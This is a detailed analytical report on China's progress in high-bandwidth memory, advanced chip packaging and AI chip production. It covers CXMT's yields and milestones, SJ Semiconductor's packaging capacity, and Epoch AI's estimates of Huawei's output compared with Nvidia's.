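HBM3E has 1,024 data wires that each carry up to 9.6 gigabits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Together, the wires can carry about 1.2 terabytes a second.

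| Generation | Data wires | Top speed per wire | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2 to 3.6 Gb/s | 0.4 to 0.5 TB/s |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 Gb/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| HBM4 (Samsung) | 2,048 | 11.7 Gb/s | 3.0 TB/s |

The speed of Samsung's HBM4 comes from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. HBM4 gains most of its bandwidth by doubling the number of wires, but Nvidia also raised the required speed per wire to more than 11 gigabits a second in the third quarter of 2025. All three suppliers had to change their designs as a result, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026). The American controls of December 2024 restrict the sale of all four generations to China.

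### Why so many stacks fail

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so small differences in skill lead to large differences in yield. If each layer succeeds independently with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers has a yield of *p*^*n*.

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with around 70% of SK Hynix's. To illustrate, if the stacks have 12 layers and all losses come from stacking, about 97% of SK Hynix's layers succeed, compared with about 87% to 90% of CXMT's. If both companies kept their own success rates per layer but built 16-layer stacks, SK Hynix's yield would fall to 62% and CXMT's to between 12% and 20%.

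Many memory dies fail before stacking, partly because HBM dies are three or four times larger than ordinary DRAM dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. In SemiAnalysis's *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) assume that about 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass testing and about 70% of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly. Together, these rates imply an overall yield of about 25%.

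Faulty dies lower the yield more than stacking failures do, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, who nonetheless call stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise the yield from 25% to only 35%, whereas perfect dies would raise it to 70%. Stacking becomes more important when CXMT moves from eight layers to 12, because at the same success rate per layer, the share of stacks that survive assembly would fall from 70% to about 59%.

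Export controls make the dies harder to improve than the stacking. CXMT's progress on dies depends on lithography, etching and deposition machines, many of which the United States restricts. Most stacking equipment is easier to get. Epoch AI lists the machines that cut, align and bond dies as uncontrolled, and those that thin wafers as lightly restricted. The main exceptions are the deposition tools that fill the TSVs with copper and the etching tools made by the American company Lam Research. Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell etching tools to China.

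Chinese toolmakers are working on substitutes for foreign tools. Naura, which has 30% of China's market for etching tools, now offers etching, deposition and cleaning equipment for HBM, and Maxwell has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder. Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready these tools were for mass production and warned that using all-new equipment could slow CXMT's progress on yield. This may already have happened, since TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed CXMT's delays to technical barriers and requirements to use domestic suppliers. In the short run, China's goal of replacing foreign tools conflicts with its goal of replacing foreign memory.

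### CXMT from 2016 to HBM3E

CXMT had to learn to make ordinary DRAM before it could try HBM. The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei started the company in 2016, when Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated the market. Its first technology came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009. CXMT says it obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and in December 2019 it licensed a large set of the patents. It also hired engineers who had worked at foreign memory makers. Hefei paid for about 80% of the first phase. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had an accumulated deficit of about RMB 36.65 billion afterward.

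CXMT's experience with DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, is the best available guide to how fast it solves yield problems. It announced mass production in 2024, but the chips had trouble at high and low temperatures, and CXMT had to redesign them and pay for new photomasks. In mid-2025 its yield was just above 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*. By October, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* cited Chinese reports of more than 80%. If both figures are right, CXMT improved very quickly after fixing the design. HBM will probably take longer, because stacking the chips causes losses that DDR5 doesn't have.

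The same DIGITIMES article reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. It soon fell behind on HBM3. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of 2026. In April, Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* cited Korean reports of a further delay. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 because customers wanted better memory for 2027.

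Production of HBM3E then began early. On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

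The HBM3E label overstates CXMT's progress. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT is making memory with roughly the performance it had promised for 2026, but in much smaller quantities.

The reports also differ on when production started. The Information reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in August, while Reuters' source said in late October that limited production would begin within two months. Both could be right, since Tom's Hardware describes the August output as risk production, meaning chips made before the product is fully qualified. Downing found that CXMT still had not reached volume production by late November.

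CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E despite poor yields because its customers have few alternatives. The memory will probably cost more than comparable foreign products, but Chinese firms already pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM bought through unofficial channels. CXMT has also sent customers an updated design that should improve yields.

### Planned capacity

CXMT still gives HBM only a small part of its factories. Wang and colleagues estimate its monthly capacity at the end of each year as follows:

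| End of year | All DRAM, wafers a month | HBM, wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

On these estimates, CXMT would make 12% of the world's HBM wafers in 2028, up from 1% in 2025. Its share of working HBM would be smaller because its yield is lower. Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives a much higher figure of roughly 60,000 HBM3 wafers a month in 2026. The lower estimate fits CXMT's documents better. About 99% of its revenue in 2025 came from ordinary memory, and the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM.

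CXMT also has a commercial reason to wait. A global memory shortage lifted its operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. In their figures for 2027 and 2028, Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT towards HBM anyway. If the pressure is weaker than they expect, HBM capacity will grow more slowly.

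Yield will matter about as much as new factories. Going from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month would multiply CXMT's output by 3.3 at a constant yield. Also doubling the yield from 25% to 50% would multiply output by 6.7 in total.

Other Chinese companies will add little before 2028. XMC, a manufacturer controlled by the flash memory maker YMTC, began an HBM project around the start of 2024 and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. It plans to use hybrid bonding, which YMTC has experience with, but in January 2026 it was still developing its TSVs. It also needs suitable DRAM dies from a company such as CXMT. Epoch AI assumes that XMC will make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. A smaller DRAM maker, JHICC, produces limited amounts of HBM2E, mainly for testing and niche uses.

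### How long Samsung and Micron needed

Samsung took about two years to qualify competitive HBM with Nvidia, even though it could buy any tool and sell to any customer. It sent Nvidia samples of HBM3 and HBM3E in 2023 and had approval to supply HBM3E by October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Secures Major Client, Restores Prestige in Both Memory and Non-Memory Sectors*. Nvidia reportedly approved the 12-layer version in September 2025, 19 months after Samsung developed it in February 2024.

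Samsung's chips ran too hot and had yield problems. In June 2025 the 12-layer version reportedly failed Nvidia's validation for the third time (TrendForce, *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA's 12-Hi HBM3E Validation*, 2025). Samsung solved the problem by redesigning the DRAM die. The chips reportedly passed in September, but TrendForce's *Samsung 12H HBM3e Reportedly Clears NVIDIA Tests After 18-Month Setback* (2025) also cites a Korean outlet that said formal approval was still to come, so the delay may have been a month or so longer than 18 months.

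Part of the delay came from Nvidia's high standards. AMD and Broadcom bought Samsung's HBM3E while Nvidia was still rejecting it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months*. Nvidia had approved an eight-layer version earlier, but only for the H20, a weaker chip it sold in China (SamMobile, 2025).

Micron was much faster than Samsung. It finished developing its 12-layer HBM3E and delivered samples in September 2024, and was mass-producing it in early 2025. SK Hynix had announced mass production in September 2024, so Micron was less than half a year behind. These dates do not show when Nvidia approved Micron's memory, so they are not fully comparable with Samsung's 19 months. Still, they suggest that Samsung's delay came largely from a flawed die and was not typical of the technology.

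After its approval, Samsung quickly narrowed the gap with SK Hynix. It postponed HBM4 from late 2025 to 2026 but began commercial shipments in February 2026, using a newer DRAM process than its rivals. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 15% in the second quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later, while SK Hynix's fell from 64% to 50%. Samsung could soon take first place, according to *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

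Sources disagree about how much of this recovery depended on Nvidia. 박 says Samsung has been shipping HBM4 to its largest customer since February, but Wang (2026), in *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*, cites industry sources who said in July that Nvidia had so far paid only for evaluation samples. Even if Samsung overtakes SK Hynix in 2027, it will have taken about four years from its first HBM3 samples to do so.

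If CXMT needed the same 19 months from August 2026, when customers were already testing its HBM3E, it would qualify in March 2028. It starts from a weaker position than Samsung did, because its most advanced process in stable production is one DRAM generation behind the one Samsung used for HBM3E. But Chinese customers are short of memory, so they have good reason to accept stacks that Nvidia would reject, much as AMD and Broadcom did with Samsung's.

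### Dates for the four milestones

| Milestone | Estimate | Time since the December 2024 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | HBM3 by October 2025, HBM3E by August 2026 | Under 1 year for HBM3, under 2 for HBM3E |
| Qualified production | 2027 | 2 to 3 years |
| Sufficient volume | Around 2030 | 5 to 6 years |
| Parity | Mid-2030s or later | 10 years or more |

CXMT had been making DRAM for years by December 2024, and it produced HBM3 samples nine years after its founding. The short time to a prototype is therefore a misleading measure of the controls' effect.

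Qualified production may already have happened, in 2026, if the unnamed supplier of Huawei's HBM is Chinese. The Information's sources expect the other chip designers to use CXMT's memory in products in 2027 if testing goes well. If it doesn't, Samsung's experience suggests 2028. The best estimate is 2027, although CXMT's earlier delays make 2028 more likely than 2026.

When China will make enough HBM depends on whose needs we count. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Chinese HBM alone could support about as much Huawei computing power as all of Huawei's memory sources do in 2026. CXMT and XMC would then make enough in 2028 to meet today's needs. But Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers are also increasing production, and each newer chip needs more memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

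CXMT could have ten times as much HBM capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, so 2030 is a reasonable date for meeting China's growing needs. But that estimate extrapolates from plans, and plans for Chinese HBM have been unreliable. In October 2025, some reports put the yield of CXMT's HBM3 only slightly below Samsung's. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues estimated CXMT's yield at about 25%.

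Estimates of how far CXMT lags foreign memory makers range from two to four years. *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* (Chen, September 2025) put the gap at two years, based on a forecast that CXMT would mass-produce HBM3E in 2026. That forecast now looks at least a year too early. A month later, DIGITIMES put the gap at three to four years, which fits the evidence better. SK Hynix began mass-producing 12-layer HBM3E in September 2024, so even if CXMT does so in 2027, it will be about three years behind, with a product that performs more like HBM3.

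The gap will probably not close this decade. Huawei's plans imply that its memory in late 2028 will be between HBM3E and HBM4, which Samsung began shipping almost three years earlier. CXMT's DRAM process is also two generations behind the one SK Hynix uses for HBM4 and three behind Samsung's. Wang and colleagues think CXMT can advance one more generation without EUV machines, as Micron did, but with growing difficulty. If CXMT needs EUV after that, it may not catch up in DRAM until China can make its own EUV machines, which is unlikely before the late 2030s.

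Huawei may be able to avoid part of this problem with a different design. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*, Huawei will present a custom HBM with 4,096 data wires and five bonded layers at a conference in February 2027. The design has four times as many wires as HBM3E, so each wire would need to carry only 2.4 gigabits a second to match HBM3E's bandwidth, and Huawei could use slower memory dies. The design depends on hybrid bonding, and China can still buy most of the equipment for it. However, five layers hold less data than 12, and a conference paper would show at most that Huawei has built a prototype.

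## How long does it take to replace TSMC's advanced packaging?

China already packages its own AI chips. Its leading packager moved into volume production after 2022, within about three years of Huawei losing access to TSMC. China will probably stay at least two years behind TSMC's largest packages through 2030, but this lag should limit its chips less than the shortage of HBM does. Stacking logic dies on top of each other is much harder. Huawei plans to do this in its AI chips from 2030, and high-volume production may well take until the mid-2030s.

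### How a package comes together

TSMC calls its main advanced packaging process CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. The factory first plates the finished logic wafer with tiny metal bumps that will carry signals and power in and out of each die. It then tests every die with fine needles to find the faulty ones. *盛合晶微招股书梳理* (Chen and Li, 2025), a broker's digest of a Chinese packager's prospectus, calls this test indispensable because a bad die would waste an expensive package.

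The interposer starts as a separate wafer. The factory makes copper-filled holes in it, like those in HBM, and adds layers of wiring on top. Machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and bond their bumps to its wiring. The factory grinds the back of the interposer until the copper shows, cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate, a larger board with coarser wiring. Each assembly then goes through a final test.

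Advanced packaging does not need advanced lithography. The Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor makes one type of interposer with wires 2 micrometres wide, more than 40 times the width of the smallest features that an immersion DUV machine prints in one pass. Its finest bumps are 20 micrometres apart, according to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). Silicon interposers have finer wires, but old machines can print those too.

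The hard part of advanced packaging is making large packages. Engineers measure package size in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a scanner can print at once, about 850 square millimetres. A larger interposer needs several exposures that join up exactly, and big, thin pieces of silicon warp. *高端先进封装* (Chen and Chen, 2025) explains that yield falls as silicon interposers grow. TSMC's newer version, CoWoS-L, avoids much of the problem by using small silicon bridges only where dies need dense connections.

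### Why small dies help a weak manufacturer

If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any defect is

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies because smaller ones are more likely to be free of defects, and the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. If SMIC's process leaves 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14% of dies the size of the 910C's would be free of defects, compared with 30% of dies the size of the 950's.

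Packaging lets Huawei make up for the lost area by joining smaller dies. If the 950's logic were a single 800 mm² die, only 9% of the dies would work. Splitting it into two smaller dies lets the factory test each one and join only the good ones, which yields more than three times as many working chips from the same wafers. A manufacturer with 0.1 defects per square centimetre would gain only about 50% from the same split. Real yields are higher than the formula suggests, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest, but the manufacturer with more defects still gains more from splitting.

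Some of this gain disappears if the packager is also weak. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that TSMC's yield on its current 5.5-reticle packages is consistently above 98%. A failed package can also waste the HBM inside it, which is Huawei's scarcest component. If 80% is right, matching TSMC's yield would give Huawei about 22% more chips from the same memory.

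### What Chinese packagers can make

SJ Semiconductor is the closest Chinese equivalent to TSMC in packaging. SMIC and JCET, China's largest packaging company, founded it in 2014, and the state's main chip fund has since invested in it, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). Li's *盛合晶微（688820.SH）* (2026) reports that the company earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from interposer-based packaging in 2024.

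The company launched its multi-die technology in 2019 and was still building and testing the production line in 2022, before volume production began. Chen and Li put its revenue from multi-die packaging at 86 million yuan in 2022 and 2.08 billion yuan in 2024, a 24-fold rise.

SJ Semiconductor is behind TSMC in at least the size of its interposers, though it describes its interposer technology as level with the world's leaders. Its largest silicon interposers in volume production measure about three reticles. TSMC routinely made 3.3-reticle packages in 2025, according to TechPowerUp, and now makes 5.5-reticle ones. In the first half of 2026, SJ Semiconductor finished developing a six-reticle process with silicon bridges, similar in principle to CoWoS-L. If it again needs one or two years to go from testing to volume production, it will reach TSMC's 2026 size in 2027 or 2028.

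SJ Semiconductor's planned capacity looks sufficient for a while. One project, with a three-year investment period, will add multi-die packaging capacity for 16,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for roughly 15 interposers the size of three reticles. If the project packaged only AI chips with interposers that size, it could package about 2.9 million a year before yield losses, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. SJ Semiconductor started building two more plants in May and June 2026, at a combined cost of 19.8 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion).

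Year-on-year growth in the company's multi-die revenue nevertheless slowed to just 2.6% in the first half of 2026. The company reports growing demand but tight supplies of the core materials for multi-die packaging. The HBM shortage may also have contributed, since a packager can't finish an HBM-based chip without the memory. The company is qualifying more Chinese suppliers of materials and equipment, so it evidently still depends on foreign ones for part of its production.

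Other Chinese packagers are larger but less specialised. JCET's 2024 revenue was almost eight times SJ Semiconductor's. Li puts JCET and its rival Tongfu in a group of traditional assembly companies, some of which mostly do only the last step of multi-die packaging, mounting the assembly on its substrate. That may change, because even companies smaller than JCET are now investing heavily. Forehope, which had about a tenth of JCET's revenue in 2024, plans to spend 10.3 billion yuan on a high-end packaging plant (Tang, 2026, *China's Forehope Electronic Pops After Unveiling Plan*).

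### TSMC's rivals outside China

Companies that face no embargo have not displaced TSMC either, although they have had years to try. Intel's method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full interposer. Intel has used it in its own products since about 2017. Samsung announced in December 2019 that it would make Baidu's Kunlun AI chip using its own interposer technology. New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* still puts both companies behind TSMC in packaging yield, but gives no figures for either.

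Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor are the main independent packagers. ASE expected about $1 billion in revenue from leading-edge packaging and testing in 2025, according to Huajin Securities' *25Q2封测总结* (2025), and Amkor's computing revenue grew by 18% in the first half of that year. Li groups both with JCET and Tongfu, so part of this growth may come from finishing assemblies that TSMC started. SJ Semiconductor's multi-die revenue in early 2025 was running at about $500 million a year, half of what ASE expected. SJ Semiconductor therefore seems to be a substantial producer by international standards already, although the two figures cover somewhat different services.

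Rivals have progressed slowly more because of customers' choices than because of the technology. A chip designer that already buys its logic dies from TSMC has little reason to send them elsewhere for packaging unless TSMC runs out of capacity. TSMC has expanded very fast to prevent that. According to TrendForce, it expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would be a 19-fold increase. Huawei can't use TSMC, so Chinese packagers get its orders without having to compete with TSMC, as Intel and Samsung had to for other customers.

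### Huawei's roadmap against TSMC's

Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each of the next two generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would then be four times as powerful as the 950. SMIC's next process will make transistors only about 20% denser, so the remaining 3.3-fold or so improvement has to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI expects most of that improvement to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

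| Year | TSMC and Nvidia | SJ Semiconductor and Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5-reticle packages in production | 3-reticle packages in production, 6-reticle process developed |
| 2027 | 9.5-reticle packages | Ascend 960 |
| 2028 | 14-reticle packages, Nvidia's first stacked logic | Ascend 970 |
| 2029 | Packages of more than 14 reticles | Ascend 980 |
| 2030 | Possibly a second Nvidia generation with stacked logic | Ascend 990, Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic |

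If Huawei got the whole factor of 3.3 from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, enough to fill three reticles before adding any memory. Huawei would therefore need something like SJ Semiconductor's six-reticle process in volume production by 2028, which is possible but leaves little room for delay. Assembly would also get harder. The 910C combines two logic dies with eight memory stacks, and its packaging yield is 80%. If all the losses came from independent errors in placing those ten parts, a package with seven logic dies and eight stacks would yield about 72%.

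TSMC will be making larger packages by then. Its 14-reticle package will hold about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TSMC (2026). Even if SJ Semiconductor started six-reticle production in 2028 and then increased package size as fast as TSMC plans to, it would not reach 14 reticles until about 2030. Nvidia can also fill its packages with logic that is about twice as dense as SMIC's. Larger packages make up for some of SMIC's lower density, but TSMC's customers also benefit from larger packages.

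Analysts disagree about how much packaging holds China back. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) lists CoWoS with advanced logic and HBM among the technologies to which China's access is "severely constrained". CEIAS, also writing in June 2026, names lithography equipment and memory as the hard bottlenecks, and Asia Times considers Chinese packaging relatively immune to American restrictions because China already has so much of the industry. Chinese designers do have trouble getting CoWoS itself, but the domestic substitute went from testing to large-scale production in about two years, and its makers can buy or build most of what they need to expand. For packages with dies side by side, China is therefore temporarily short of capacity and behind on package size, but neither problem looks like a lasting technical barrier.

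### Where hybrid bonding changes the answer

Huawei's plan for the 2030s is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two or more stacked layers of transistors. Signals can then take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die. Solder bumps can't provide enough connections between the layers, so Huawei depends on copper-to-copper hybrid bonding.

The first test is a phone chip, the Kirin 2026. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*, Huawei reports that the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its predecessor. The new figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. The transistors are no smaller, and the second layer uses more of SMIC's wafers.

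Stacking can also undo the advantage of small dies. Epoch AI expects LogicFolding to rely mainly on wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins two whole wafers before anyone cuts them into dies. The factory can't pick out the good dies first, so a working stack needs two good dies that happen to face each other. Its yield is the same as that of one flat die with their combined area:

exp(−*A* × *D*)² = exp(−2*A* × *D*)

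Here *A* is the area of each die and *D* is the defect density. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 100 of the 950's logic dies would include 30 good ones, enough for 15 side-by-side pairs. If the same 100 dies were bonded into 50 stacks without first removing the bad ones, four or five stacks would work, even if the bonding itself never failed. Placing tested dies one by one on a wafer avoids this loss, but the machine must align every die very precisely.

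Phone chips are a much easier place to start. They are small, so a larger share are free of defects, and they give off perhaps 10 watts of heat, compared with hundreds for an AI chip. *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, from the research firm TechInsights, is sceptical of the whole approach. It cites rising costs, heat and gaps in design software, and finds little new in the approach.

Export controls are not the main obstacle so far, and China seems to be buying many bonding machines. Besi, the leading Dutch maker of die-bonding machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The existing controls matter more for later steps, such as raising yields and adding a third layer. China's access to bonding machines depends on European governments continuing to allow the sales. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented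 its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, but it has to work reliably in production before it can replace Besi's machines.

SJ Semiconductor has tested its full hybrid bonding process but has not begun volume production. Its interposers took about four years to go from launch to volume production, even though they carried pre-tested dies. A first folded Ascend chip in 2030 is therefore plausible. Making hundreds of thousands a year at a reasonable yield will probably take until 2032 or later, unless SMIC sharply reduces its defects or Huawei switches to bonding pre-tested dies. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a process that packs transistors far more densely than SMIC's.

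## How many AI chips can China make or obtain in the meantime?

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with as much raw computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese companies can also buy or rent Nvidia chips, potentially in amounts as large as Huawei's entire output. But in November 2026, most of the chips they had been cleared to buy were stuck in Hong Kong, and the US government had just restricted renting.

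### SMIC's 7 nm chips

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on immersion DUV machines bought from ASML. For the finest layers it uses quadruple patterning, a form of multipatterning. The factory prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Repeating the process turns each wall into two, so each printed line becomes four. The 43 nm features that these machines print in one exposure can therefore in principle shrink to about 11 nm.

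The walls run in unbroken parallel rows, so the factory needs more exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap. Each of these steps takes machine time and can ruin some dies. If 20 extra steps each ruined 1% of the dies, together they would ruin about 18%. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the journal American Affairs, describes SMIC as pushing its ASML machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

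Epoch AI puts the density of N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about half the 224 million of N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach about 137 million. TSMC plans two further generations by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold density advantage to last through 2030.

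Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's N+3 process is good enough for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which is made on N+3. TechInsights accepts that the process works for phones but concludes that it is not viable for AI chips, because it expects low yields on their much larger dies. According to Epoch AI, however, Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip is made on N+3 and has been in mass production since the first quarter of 2026.

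Both could be right, because a factory can produce many chips at a yield that would be unprofitable for an ordinary business. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. About 35% of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies would work. A wafer holds roughly 140 of these dies, which would yield enough working ones for about 25 two-die chips, or 20 if a fifth fail in packaging. At that rate, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 54,000 wafers.

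*Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SMIC has enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. Huawei would therefore need less than one month of SMIC's capacity to make a million 950s, and less than three months even at a yield of 10%. These numbers are rough because only part of that capacity runs N+3, and SMIC also has to make phone processors and other designers' AI chips. Still, they suggest that low yields make the 950 expensive but don't prevent Huawei from making a million.

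The same essay gives three million a year as the upper bound for all Chinese AI chips, based on 100,000 wafers a year with 30 good dies each. But it also includes a forecast that Chinese factories could process close to 100,000 advanced wafers every month by the end of 2026, partly thanks to Huawei's own new plants. The bound therefore holds only if AI chips get no more than about a twelfth of that capacity. According to the essay itself, the number could be much higher if SMIC gave AI chips priority.

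### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Memory is the tighter limit, so Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory can support. It then converts those chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed with the H100's in FP8, an 8-bit number format. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C does not natively support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it in a 16-bit format.

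| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI publishes the chip counts and the total of 880,000. The split in the last column is calculated with Epoch's conversion rule, and the 910C's share is what remains of the total.

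Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's current B300. Huawei's total output is just under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and would be only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

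Nearly 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from 910Cs, which depend on the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI starts from a stockpile of about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks and assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 needed about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining roughly 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000.

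Huawei stockpiled logic dies as well. In 2024 it got around the export controls by using an intermediary to obtain about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC. Once the memory stockpile is gone, Huawei will need about 670,000 extra Ascend 950s a year to replace the computing power of the 910Cs.

LPDDR, which half of Huawei's chips already use, could make up for part of the HBM shortage. But the 950PR, which uses LPDDR, has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further AI chips with LPDDR. Those plans could change if HBM stays scarce. Even Nvidia, which has the world's largest allocation of HBM, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip.

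### When memory stops being the main limit

To see what Huawei could sustain, Epoch AI also models its output with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out stockpiles, smuggling and LPDDR. On this basis Huawei makes 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. In 2028 it makes just under a million, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million. The gap has two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

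| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

In 2026, most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia comes from a shortage of memory. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia, it would trail by a factor of only 2.7. By 2028, matching Nvidia's memory would still leave it behind by a factor of nine, because Nvidia is moving to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Huawei could copy this and put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's output could become the limit instead.

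The 2028 result depends heavily on how much HBM Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, a chip it has not finished. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, while reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If each chip had a terabyte, the same supply of HBM would make only about a quarter as many chips, and the gap would be roughly 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

The comparison also depends on the measure. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. But peak speeds overstate how Huawei's chips perform in practice, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

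The Chinese side of the model is also uncertain. Besides CXMT's poor yields, it depends on a guess about Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM, which falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers compete for it. The model also assumes that CXMT reaches its published capacity estimates only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by three quarters. They are reasonable for a factory that is still expanding, but if CXMT added its capacity early in the year, Huawei could have made several hundred thousand more chips. Still, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times in 2028 even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

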